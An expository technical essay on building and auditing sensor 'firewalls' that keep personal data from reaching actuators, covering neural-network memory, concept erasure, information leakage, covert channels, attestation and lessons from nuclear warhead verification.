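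After each message, the gate resets the processor by cutting its power for one second. When the power returns, start-up code in permanent memory overwrites the working memory before the processor reads a new frame. The heat array stays on because such arrays can need several seconds to settle. Even if someone installed a program designed to keep frames, the 8 kilobytes of working memory could hold only 85 of them, and the processor has nowhere else to save them. The drawback of permanent memory is that improving the detector means replacing a chip.

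The retention window for the whole device is ten seconds. It has to be longer than the five seconds the controller holds a bit, because a door that is still moving also reveals the previous bit. After someone touches the contact strip, the window is one minute, to allow for the 30-second timer and the door's next movement. The minute runs from the last contact, because an object stuck in the doorway would keep restarting the timer. The reference memory is a declared exception, and an auditor should treat it as a setting when comparing two runs.

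A spring opens the door whenever the motor loses power. If the processor stops, the gate receives no pulses and sends a 1. If the gate loses power or a wire breaks, the light goes out, which the controller also reads as a 1. The dangerous failure is a light that stays on, because the door would remain shut. A separate timer therefore turns the light off after six seconds unless the gate renews it. If the optocoupler's detector is at fault instead, pressing a button beside the door cuts the motor's power, and the spring opens the door.

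A short circuit across the gate could connect the processor directly to the optocoupler. To limit how much data could then leak, a resistor and capacitor after the gate slow the line to about one change a second. At one bit per change, sending a single frame would take nearly 13 minutes, although the timing of each change could carry some extra information.

These choices assume that an open door is safe. If the door also has to hold back a fire, the spring must close it instead, and the builder has to repeat the hazard analysis.

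## When a neural network does the sensing or the acting

A neural network could replace the corridor sensor's hand-written detector and would probably handle thick coats better. It could also be very small. A network that takes in 64 temperatures, computes 16 intermediate values and produces one output has 1,057 weights, which fit in about a kilobyte of permanent memory.

Nobody decides what the 16 intermediate values represent. In hand-written software, an auditor can find the variable that holds a running average and ask the builder to remove it. But training sets a network's weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce mistakes, and a single intermediate value may depend on presence, height and the radiator at once.

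Those values can also contain much more than the task needs. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) examined DeepMoji, a network trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which emoji suits a sentence. Using only DeepMoji's internal values, a second network predicted which of two racial groups a tweet's author belonged to with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This was an easy case because the race labels were themselves estimated from location and wording, but the second network also predicted gender and age correctly about 67% of the time.

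### Where a network keeps what it has sensed

A network can hold sensor data in at least five places, and restarting the machine does not clear all of them.

| Place | What it holds | What clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Values that the network computes from the current input | The next input, or a power cut |
| Recurrent state | Values that the network carries over from one input to the next | A reset to the starting values, or a power cut |
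| Attention cache | Values for every earlier item in the input | Deleting the cache, or a power cut if no copy went to disk |
| Written memory | Notes that the system saved to a file or database | Deleting the notes |
| Weights that change during use | Effects of the examples the network learned from | Reloading the original weights |

A recurrent state can retain information much longer than its designer expects. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes simulated robots that could sense only their own movement and had no built-in component for making maps. After training, they reached their goals about 95% of the time in unfamiliar environments, and their recurrent states contained maps. The robots used about 1,000 steps of past experience, which at the corridor's ten frames a second would be 100 seconds, ten times the device's normal retention window.

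The same result matters for acting. A robot whose camera is behind a firewall might still map a building by tracking how its wheels turn, so the designer has to include motion sensors among those the firewall covers.

Transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, use an attention cache to store the values they compute for each word, so they don't have to recompute them every time they produce a new one. These values look nothing like text, but Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard transformer language model almost never gives two different inputs the same final internal state. Here "almost never" means that the probability of a collision is zero if the weights start out random, and that ordinary training keeps it at zero.

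Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the text from the activations of one layer. The state at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so SIPIT tries possible first tokens (words or parts of words) until the network produces a matching state. It keeps that token and moves on to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test texts exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens. It also worked on two larger models with weights rounded to 4 bits.

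SIPIT needs the states at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery of the text from the last state alone to future work, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also treats the remaining difficulty as computational. The proof covers text, and it is still an open question whether it extends to networks that process images. But a builder whose machine converts speech to text should treat a stored cache as a stored transcript.

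The corridor sensor avoids most of these problems. It cuts power to its processor every five seconds, which clears the activations and any recurrent state. Its weights would sit in permanent memory, where use cannot change them, and it has nowhere to write notes. A software agent that saves notes between sessions is much harder to clear, because restarting the network leaves the notes in place for it to read again.

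Even after all of these places are cleared, the network keeps whatever it learned before installation. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that any sufficiently capable agent that can pursue many different goals must encode a model of its environment in its activations. General knowledge of this kind, such as how fast people walk, breaks neither condition, but it makes the permitted bits more useful for working out who is there, as a staff rota would.

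### Putting a price on information

A builder can try to train a network to keep only what its task needs. The information bottleneck does this by charging for information. Let X be the input, Z the network's representation of it and Y the fact the task needs. Training tries to maximise:

I(Z; Y) − β I(X; Z)

The first term rewards information about Y. The second penalizes all information about X, and β sets the penalty per bit. If β is zero, there is no penalty for keeping extra detail, and if it is high enough, the best representation is empty.

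Mutual information is hard to compute for images, so Alemi and Fischer (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced the objective with a bound that a network can be trained on. For each input x, the network produces a spread of possible values, p(z|x), and the machine picks one at random. The charge then depends on how far that spread is from a fixed reference distribution, q(z):

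I(X; Z) ≤ average over x of D(p(z|x) ‖ q(z))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

By the data processing inequality, this limit holds for every probe, including ones nobody has invented yet. But it is an average, so a rare input could still leak completely, and it applies only to inputs like those the builder measured. It also depends on the machine making the random choice, so it no longer applies if an engineer replaces the random value with the middle of the spread to make the output steadier. The penalty is the same for every kind of detail, so a bit about someone's height is penalized no more than a bit about whether she is there.

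### Training against an adversary

Adversarial removal targets a particular fact. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, one network, the encoder, turned each tweet into a list of numbers. A second, the classifier, used the numbers for a harmless task, such as deciding whether the tweet was positive or negative or whether it mentioned another user. A third, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same numbers. Training adjusted the adversary to improve its predictions and the encoder to make those predictions worse.

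Elazar and Goldberg used at least 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing in each case, with equal numbers from each group. The adversary's accuracy fell to between 49% and 54%, so the training appeared to have worked. They then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, with the same design and data as the adversary.

| Task and attribute | Attacker without removal | Attacker after removal | Task accuracy without and with removal |
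|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The attacker's accuracy was even higher on tweets that neither network was trained on, reaching 59.7% for sentiment and race. Using five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy on the original test from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, training on the main task failed. None of the methods Elazar and Goldberg tried removed all of the protected information.

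The gap probably exists because the adversary is trained against an encoder that changes at every step, while the attacker is trained against a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg found that attackers beat guessing even on the encoder's training tweets, so the encoder had not simply memorised how to clean those.

An accuracy of 56% may still be harmful when a sensor in a corridor detects the same people every day, because its guesses about each person can be combined. If each guess were right 56% of the time and the mistakes were independent, a majority vote over 101 guesses would be right about 89% of the time. The true figure would be lower because real mistakes would be partly related, for example when the person wears the same coat each day.

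### Removing a concept with linear algebra

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the adversary with a formula. According to *LEACE* (2023), it guarantees the following. Let X be the edited representation and Z the concept to remove, such as whether someone is tall. Then no linear predictor, meaning one of the form b + AX, has a lower expected loss than the best predictor that ignores X. This holds for every non-negative loss that is convex in the prediction, which covers most of the losses used in training. The guarantee is equivalent to a simple condition on averages:

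E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i

In other words, tall and short people must have the same average representation. The formula that achieves this is:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. This edit changes the data the least on average of all the linear edits that meet the condition.

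The loss in performance depends on how much the task relies on the removed concept. When the researchers removed gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Removing information about parts of speech from every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random directions instead had no measurable effect.

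The paper's summary overstates its proof when it says that LEACE prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept. Suppose a value is always 0 when the corridor is empty, but when someone is there, it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 the tenth time. The average is 0 either way, so LEACE changes nothing. Yet if both situations are equally common, a rule that reports a person whenever the value is above 0.5 is right 95% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a related point about scores that rank people. It also warns that equal overall averages can hide differences within groups. If tall people produce higher values by day and lower ones by night, the differences may cancel out overall, but anyone who knows the time can still use them.

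LEACE also does nothing to remove the presence bit that is split between two memory cells, because each cell's average value is the same whether or not someone is there.

### When erased information comes back

Methods that also aim to stop nonlinear probes have improved, but *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described the problem as largely open. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested earlier methods on three text datasets. The best of these methods left gender or race predictable at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

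Obliviator changes the representation in stages to reduce a measure of statistical dependence, and it brought its developers' probes close to chance. On representations from a DeepSeek model, it removed gender with only a mild loss of accuracy at predicting professions, provided it had the profession labels. It estimates dependence from a sample, and the trade-off between erasure and accuracy got worse when the researchers skewed the sample. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives a guarantee against nonlinear probes from full independence, but a builder still has to show that training achieved independence.

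Removing information from weights is at least as hard. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studied language models after "unlearning", which in this case was training meant to remove hazardous knowledge of biology or computer security. Further training on a few relevant examples fully restored the knowledge, while training on unrelated examples did not. Deleting selected weights also restored much of it. The model could have newly learned some of what returned after further training, but deleting weights cannot add knowledge, so the information must still have been there.

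*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the return of unlearned material to existing methods mostly altering the strongest components of a model's representation, which further training easily restores. Altering weaker components instead made recovery harder. *BLADE* (2026), another new method, reports that its results still suffer when someone retrains the model on the removed material.

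The results for image generators are similar. *BARRIER* (2026) compares seven methods, including its own, for editing a model so that it doesn't generate nudity. Before any attack, the edited models still generated nudity in 1% to 20% of tests. The most effective of three attacks raised this to 38% to 86% for six of the methods. The seventh, STEREO, stayed at about 4%, so a method can strongly resist known attacks.

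A firewall is safer if the network's weights are fixed before installation, because the network then never learns from what it senses and has nothing to unlearn.

### What happens when both sides train together

Suppose an engineer uses one neural network for sensing and another for acting, and trains them together to make the door work as well as possible. Training then rewards passing along any detail that helps, whether or not the gate's declaration allows it. If the gate carries a 32-bit confidence score, the sensing network can encode walking speed or height in the last few digits, and the acting network can learn to decode them. An inspector who saw 0.97134 would still take it for an ordinary confidence score.

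In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler found this in a system that nobody had designed to hide anything. They trained one network to turn aerial photographs into street maps and another to turn the maps back into photographs, using about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. Training rewarded realistic maps and reconstructed photographs that matched the originals. These goals conflict because a map should leave out most of what a photograph contains.

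One photograph had black dots on a white roof. The map showed that area as solid grey, but the second network put the dots back. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast, they found that parts of the map that looked blank contained faint variations, which the first network was using to store details of the photograph. The second network also became more sensitive to such variations during training.

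Research on concept bottleneck models shows the same problem in a design much closer to a firewall. One network reduces an image to a list of named facts, called concepts, and a second makes a decision from the list alone. Joint training minimises

λL_c + L_y

where L_c measures mistakes about the concepts, L_y measures mistakes in the decision, and λ sets how much the concepts matter. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) gave the second network only one concept at a time. After joint training, it made far fewer mistakes than the true value of the concept would allow, so the first network must have been sending something more.

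Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, showed how the leak grows. In their test, the networks had to decide whether at least one of two concepts was true. When λ was low, the score for the first concept strongly predicted both the second concept and the final answer. They warn that an incomplete list of concepts makes leakage more likely. A gate that lets through too little for the task therefore makes the machine perform badly, and joint training also pushes the networks to get around it.

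### Separate training, rounding and noise

Training the two sides separately removes that reason. The builder trains the detector only to tell whether someone is there, trains the controller on the correct answers, and never adjusts the detector based on the controller's mistakes.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), separately trained networks misidentified bird species 24.0% of the time and jointly trained ones 19.9%. The difference was small on knee X-rays. Some of the joint networks' advantage may come from leakage, and a firewall's builder has to give up that part anyway. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out another drawback of separate training, that a controller trained only on correct answers doesn't encounter the detector's mistakes until it is in use.

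The builder can instead finish the detector first and then train the controller on its real output. But *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) notes that researchers have found leakage here too when the output is a graded score. A thick coat might lower the score even if nobody trained the detector to report coats, and the controller could learn to use that difference.

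Rounding the score to one bit removes most of this detail. Parisini and colleagues go further, claiming that separate training with binary concepts rules out leakage by definition, but *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may remain a problem whatever form the concepts take. The warning is the safer guide for a firewall, because the bit can still depend partly on someone's coat, even though rounding limits how much each message can carry. Rounding also discards the detector's uncertainty.

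Adding noise destroys large hidden messages more reliably than small ones. In Chu and colleagues' system, noise of about 1% of the brightness range ruined the reconstructions, and so did ordinary JPEG compression. But those networks had trained without noise, and training with it might produce a code that survives it. If the hidden signal is as powerful as the noise, each pixel can still carry half a bit. A greyscale map of 256×256 pixels could then hide 32,768 bits, enough for 42 frames from the heat array.

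The corridor sensor works better without added noise, because noise in a one-bit message means sometimes sending the wrong answer. Halving the information that the bit can carry requires flipping it about 11% of the time, and a controller that wrongly receives a 0 may close the door on someone.

A builder can also recreate some of the pressure of joint training by how she selects a detector. If she trains 1,000 detectors separately and keeps the one that makes the door work best, she may pick one whose mistakes happen to give the controller useful information. The effect is weak, since choosing one of 1,000 adds at most about 10 bits of information to the design, but it is a good reason to choose the detector by how well it detects people. The simplest protection is to have no network on the acting side, since a door controller that receives one bit hardly needs one.

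### What a failed probe means

As with the encrypted frames, a network's activations may still contain a fact that a probe failed to find. The failure shows only that this kind of probe, trained on that much data from that part of the network, could not find it. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary failed as a probe, but a network identical to it, trained afterwards, succeeded. The case is stronger for language models, because Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that the input is still in the activations even when every probe fails.

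The test also needs enough visits to detect a small leak. With 100 visits to the corridor, split evenly between two groups, chance alone typically moves a probe's accuracy by 5 percentage points, so the test could not distinguish a leak that gives the probe 56% accuracy from guessing. With 10,000 visits, chance typically moves the accuracy by half a point, and the same leak would be obvious.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the machine uses it. Earlier research found that linear probes recover parts of speech best from the early layers of BERT, a language model, but in the *LEACE* experiments, removing that information did the most damage in layer 11, near the end. The difference between presence and use matters less for a firewall than for research into how networks work. If a probe finds someone's height in the door controller's memory, and it could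 only have come from the sensors, the no-reach condition has already failed, even if the height never changes how the door moves.

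## Auditing the firewall

An auditor who finds no trace of the sensor data on the acting side still has to show that she looked everywhere it could have been. She starts by mapping the paths from the sensor to the motor so she can decide where to put her instruments.

### Mapping the paths

The auditor starts at each sensor and maps every connection through which it could influence the motor. In the corridor device, the declared path runs from the heat array through the processor, the gate and the optocoupler to the door controller. The contact strip has a separate path to the motor's power switch. The auditor then adds the connections that a wiring diagram usually leaves out. The two power supplies plug into the same building mains, and the wall carries heat and vibration from one circuit board to the other. The fault lamp shines into a corridor where someone could later install a light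 sensor. The map should also include any technicians who plug the same laptop into both sides.

Next she compares the map with the real device. She reads the code, photographs and X-rays each board, traces its connections, and asks the builder to explain any part that isn't in the design. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) gives two rules for equipment that rival states have to trust. The design may not contain "black boxes", parts that one side doesn't fully understand, and the documentation must be detailed enough for an outsider to build a copy.

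Chips are the weak point of this check. According to Kowitt and colleagues, the components inside an information barrier's chips are likely to be about 50 nanometres across, which is too small for X-ray imaging. The auditor can read all of the software in the corridor's processor, but she can't confirm that the processor contains only the circuits in its data sheet. The builder should therefore make the gate, which limits what a processor with hidden circuits can send, from parts large enough to inspect. Kowitt and colleagues built a counter from such parts that shows its total on a row of lights. They also mention a proposal to use computers from the 1980s for the same reason.

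### Searching for covert channels

To search for covert channels, the auditor lists everything the two sides share. A shared resource is suspicious if the sensing side can change it and the acting side can detect the change.

| Shared resource | How the sensing side could send | How the acting side could receive |
|---|---|---|
| Building mains | Draw more or less current | Measure its own supply voltage |
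| Wall and air | Heat up the processor | Read the motor's temperature sensor |
| Radio waves | Switch a signal on a long wire | Pick it up on any other long wire |
| Message timing | Send pulses to the gate early or late | Time each change at the optocoupler |
| Fault lamp | Send invalid pulse counts | Detect the light, if anyone adds a light sensor |

An auditor can test these channels by loading a spare device with a program written to leak, which switches the processor between busy and idle in a known pattern. She then looks for that pattern on the acting side, averaging over many repetitions to detect a signal much weaker than the surrounding noise. Watching the device do its normal job is a poorer test, because a program that isn't written to leak doesn't use these channels.

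The standard formula for the most a noisy channel can carry is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is in bits a second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, S is the signal's power and N is the noise power. Suppose the auditor finds a signal in the supply voltage with a bandwidth of 1 hertz and 1% of the noise power. Nobody would notice it on an oscilloscope, but it could carry about 1,240 bits a day, or 7% of what the gate itself can leak. A better filter on the power supply would probably be cheaper than arguing about whether that is acceptable.

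The search can miss any leak that isn't on the auditor's list. Even seL4's developers overlooked some leaks, and a door has many more physical side effects than a kernel does.

### Three thousand paired runs

A paired-run test can catch a leak even if the auditor doesn't know which path the leak takes. She puts a heated panel in front of the array to show it any pattern of warm patches. After restarting both sides, she shows one scene for 20 seconds and records the controller's memory, the motor current, the door's position and the messages from the gate. She then restarts the device and shows a different scene that should produce the same messages, such as two short people walking past instead of one tall person standing still. If the messages match, everything she records on the acting side should match too.

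An auditor can check whether two copies of memory match exactly, but a motor never draws exactly the same current twice, even when the scene is unchanged. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) describes how Guha and colleagues handled a similar problem when studying online advertising. They posed as one web user twice and as a different user once. The difference between the two identical visits showed how much the advertisements varied even when the user was the same. The auditor can likewise show the first scene twice and use the difference between those runs as a baseline.

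Tschantz and colleagues recommend a permutation test for small differences. Suppose the auditor records the motor current in ten runs of each of two scenes. There are 184,756 ways to divide the 20 recordings into two groups of ten. If the scene has no effect, the real division is no more likely than any other to show a large difference. If only 1% of the divisions produce a difference at least as large as the real one, chance alone would produce such a result about 1% of the time.

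Tschantz and colleagues also prove that a system violates noninterference exactly when the protected inputs can have a causal effect on what the observer sees while the other inputs stay fixed. An ordinary scientific experiment is therefore the right way to test for a violation. As in a drug trial, the auditor has to randomize the order of the scenes. If she showed all the tall people in the morning and all the short ones in the afternoon, a motor that ran faster as the building warmed up would look like a leak.

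One confirmed difference is enough to fail the device, because no sensor data may reach the acting side except through the messages. If she finds none, she can calculate how often differences might still occur. Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen pair of scenes produces a difference she can detect. The chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

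(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

Finding no difference in 3,000 trials therefore puts an upper limit of about 0.1% on the rate. At a minute per trial, the test takes 50 hours. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials, or nearly six years.

A rate of 0.1% could still mean about four leaks a day, since a day contains 4,320 periods of 20 seconds. The limit also applies only to the kinds of scene she sampled. If her list had no wheelchairs, the result is no evidence about how often the system leaks when it senses people in wheelchairs. A dishonest supplier could also make the leak start only when the array detects one particular pattern of heat, which the auditor would almost certainly never produce by chance.

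Tschantz and colleagues prove a stronger limit for systems that the tester can neither open nor reset, such as a company's advertising service. No test of this kind can soundly establish that there is no leak, because a different system could have given the same responses during the test and still leak on some other input. The corridor device is easier to audit because the auditor can restart it and read its code. If she could only restart it, she could not rule out a program that behaves perfectly for 3,000 runs and leaks on the next one.

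The same recordings can show whether the messages depend on anything besides presence. Suppose the detector misses 10 of 1,000 tall visitors and 40 of 1,000 short ones. That difference is too large to be chance. If tall and short visitors are equally common, each message sent while someone is present carries about 0.007 bits about height. The builder then has to decide whether this is an acceptable flaw or evidence that the detector is covertly passing on other information.

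The heated panel also prevents the door from affecting what the array detects, so the auditor should repeat some trials in a real corridor. A leak that appears only there may depend on the surroundings, such as warm air from the open door. In a comparable example from Tschantz and colleagues, Google passes information to an advertiser, whose response changes what Google shows. The leak exists in the two companies together but not in Google alone.

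### Reading memory after the retention window

An auditor can check whether the system keeps sensor data too long by planting a pattern she will recognise, as mapmakers sometimes add a fake street to identify copies of their map. She shows the array a chequerboard of hot and cold squares, waits until the ten-second retention window has passed, stops the processor and searches every memory for the pattern.

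The search finds plain copies but misses encrypted or averaged ones. To find those, she disconnects the heat array and feeds recorded frames straight into the processor, so that sensor noise can't differ between runs. She does two runs that start with different frames but share the same last ten seconds. At the end, all 65,536 bits of the processor's working memory should match between the runs, and so should the memory in the gate and the door controller. The builder has to explain any bit that differs, even if a probe can't tell what it means.

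She repeats the test while causing faults on purpose. She cuts the power halfway through a frame, crashes the processor, sends invalid pulse counts to the gate and holds the contact strip down. The strip has its own one-minute limit, so she has to time the runs where she holds it down from the last contact.

Reading memory usually requires a debugging port, which would let anyone with a cable read the current frame. The builder should therefore leave the port working only on units made for audit and permanently disable it on the rest. The tested and installed devices then differ slightly, and the auditor has to check that difference separately.

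### Checking that the installed device is the audited one

Reading the source code helps only if the processor runs a program made from that code. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Developers achieve this by keeping details such as the date and folder names out of the file. The auditor compiles the program herself, computes its hash, a short fingerprint that practically no other file shares, and compares it with the hash of the program in the device.

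A corrupted compiler produces the same corrupted program for everyone who uses it. Norway and the United Kingdom wrote the software for their information barrier twice, once in Ada, a high-level language, and once in assembly code, to find out whether one would be easier to check. Assembly code corresponds closely to the processor's instructions, so an auditor has to trust less translation, but it is harder to read.

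Attestation lets the auditor check a machine remotely. When the machine starts, protected hardware computes a hash of the software before it runs. The auditor sends a random number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The hardware signs that number and the hash with a private key, and she checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. If everything matches, she has evidence of which software started, but she still has to audit that software to find out what it does.

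In 2025, several research teams showed that someone with physical access to a server can undermine this evidence. The teams placed inexpensive circuit boards between a server's processor and its memory to intercept or redirect encrypted data, and some recovered the keys used to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can produce a valid signature for software that isn't running. Chip manufacturers generally exclude such physical attacks from their security promises.

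Remote attestation is useful against an intruder who breaks in over the network, but weak against whoever controls the server room. Many firewalls are meant to protect people from the owner of the equipment, who has full physical access to it. An auditor of such a firewall needs locks, seals and site visits as well as cryptographic signatures.

The corridor device has no network connection, and adding one for attestation would create a new path out of the sensing side. Instead, an inspector can remove the processor's permanent memory chip and read it with her own equipment. In a building with 500 doors, she might choose 50 at random and keep the choice secret until she arrives. If someone has altered 25 of the devices, she has about a 93% chance of choosing at least one of them. If someone has altered only the device outside one person's office, the chance is 10%. Random checks are good at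 finding widespread tampering, but anyone with a specific reason to worry about one door should be able to request its inspection.

### When the inspector may not look inside

Nuclear inspectors have a harder job than someone auditing a door. An inspector must verify a warhead without learning its design, so she may not look inside the container. She usually may not look inside the measuring equipment either once it has measured a warhead.

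Arms-control specialists call the two sides of this problem certification and authentication. The host, who owns the warhead, certifies that the equipment will not reveal secrets. The inspector authenticates the equipment by satisfying herself that its answer is true. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A green bulb connected to a battery reveals nothing about a warhead, and a full radiation spectrum would convince almost any inspector but give away the design.

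The host and the inspector both want to be the last to examine the equipment in private, since whoever has it last could alter it. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron propose to solve this with several identical copies. The two sides design the equipment together, and the host certifies every copy. The inspector then chooses one at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home, where she can cut it apart. Both sides test the chosen equipment together before using it.

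Taking home more copies makes it harder for the host to cheat undetected. Suppose the host prepares ten copies, she uses one, and her examination of those she takes home always finds tampering. If she takes one home, a host who rigs five copies has a 28% chance that she uses a rigged copy and takes home a clean one. If she takes three home, the host's best strategy is to rig two, and the chance of success falls to 13%.

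MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool* that random selection moves the authentication problem but doesn't remove it. The inspector gains time and privacy to examine a copy, but has to be sure that nobody changes either unit after she chooses. This is difficult when one of them is a large machine in the host's building, far from the border. The paper suggests building equipment from small modules that are easy to ship, although very small modules are easier to lose track of.

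In the corridor, passers-by are the ones who need protection from leaks, but they have no control over the equipment, whereas a warhead's owner can refuse any device it doesn't trust. To give passers-by a comparable safeguard, the building's owner would have to let someone the passers-by trust choose the units and take some away.

### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a way to inspect plutonium from nuclear weapons while it was still in classified form. Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the IAEA's normal inspection system could not do this. The intended instrument, AVNG, combined a neutron counter with a germanium gamma-ray detector.

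*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a system that had to determine whether plutonium was present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and whether the mass was above an agreed threshold. Inspectors would see only yes-or-no answers.

The specification resembles a knowledge firewall. The computers had no disks and kept all secret data in memory that loses its contents without power. Their software was in read-only memory. Operators could only choose among four types of measurement with simple switches. Data entered or left through one-way links. The equipment was to take neutron and gamma-ray measurements at the same time, because calculating the mass required both, and taking them one after the other would have meant storing the first for longer.

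A separate "security watchdog" cut the power if anyone opened the equipment during a secret measurement, and kept it off until someone switched the equipment to open mode, in which inspectors could see the raw data from harmless samples. The watchdog was connected to the measuring equipment only through the power supply, so the measuring computers received no signal showing which mode they were in. This made it harder to program them to work correctly only while inspectors could see the data.

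American experts built two prototypes and demonstrated them in 1999 and 2000. Both had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when there was no diagnostic information, and the builders spent a long time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggest using another one-way link to display error codes to the host but not the inspector. The corridor's fault lamp serves a similar purpose, but it can show only that something has gone wrong.

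Inspectors normally check an instrument by measuring something whose contents they already know, but here they could examine only unclassified samples, which might differ greatly from the real plutonium. Langner and colleagues proposed an electronic simulator that imitates a detector's pulses, so that inspectors could test every part of the system except the detector without relying on the host's samples.

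The three parties never put the system into use. Political support faded, although scientists kept developing the instrument and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. According to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, Shea listed instrument authentication among the issues the Initiative had left unresolved.

### Norway and the United Kingdom

Norway and the United Kingdom tried their information barrier on cobalt in 2009 and later on plutonium, where it checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded a threshold. In autumn 2012, they tested it at Dounreay in Scotland on samples weighing hundreds of grams, with European inspectors present. They improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples.

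In their 2015 report, Norway and the United Kingdom still called the device a research tool. It worked in a laboratory, but they had not settled how to interpret a pass or fail when nobody knew the object's composition. Even a reliable detector makes mistakes, so an inspector who sees one red light has to judge whether the host is cheating or the instrument is wrong.

Exercises by Britain and Norway showed how little the instrument can achieve by itself. In December 2010, Norwegians played inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site. For security reasons, the hosts would not explain how the container was built or provide plans of the building. The inspectors therefore couldn't judge whether the seals would work or whether the hosts could fool the detector, and they left without a suitable inspection plan.

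People also disagreed about what checking was reasonable. In an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011, the inspectors had not expected to have to justify certain authentication tasks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. An agreement to audit a building's sensors should specify in advance what checking is reasonable, including which devices the auditor may destroy and who pays for them.

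Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust, which is a belief about someone's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. Familiarity can make an inspector mistake trust for confidence. If a friendly host answers all her questions, she may feel that the instrument is reliable without having any new evidence that it is.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Tests of general attributes also let the host work out how much material it could remove and still pass, once it has agreed on a threshold with the inspector. Comparing each warhead with a trusted reference warhead is stricter, but it requires the equipment to handle much more detailed secrets.

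Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed making the comparison without measuring the secret, in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their earlier conference paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, with the same secret number in both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. Equal totals show that the bags match, but Bob can't work out how many marbles they held because he never learned how many were already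 in the buckets.

For warheads, the marbles become neutron counts. A neutron beam passes through each warhead to an array of detectors, which would normally produce an image. The host first loads the same secret random numbers into two arrays. In the conference version, each detector keeps only three bits of its count, so its value runs from 0 to 7 and then starts again. If r is the secret starting value, x the count from the reference warhead and y the count from the warhead under inspection, the two detectors show

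u = (r + x) mod 8 and v = (r + y) mod 8

If r is 5 and x is 4, for example, u is 1. Because r is equally likely to be any of the eight values, so is u, whatever x was. Someone who sees only one array therefore learns nothing about the warhead. When the inspector subtracts one array from the other, r disappears:

u − v = x − y (mod 8)

If the warheads match, only random counting errors remain. In computer simulations, the comparison revealed the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the replacement of plutonium with lead.

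The host could try to hide a fake by loading the two arrays with different numbers that cancel the difference between the fake and a genuine warhead. The inspector prevents this by choosing at random which array to use with which warhead. If the host guesses wrong, the difference shows up. Each round has a 50% chance of exposing the cheating, so the host has about a 3% chance of escaping detection over five rounds. Glaser (2015), in slides for a talk at Los Alamos, rounds this to 95% confidence. In the version the slides describe, the host loads each array with the negative of the expected image. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about the same total, leaving a blank picture.

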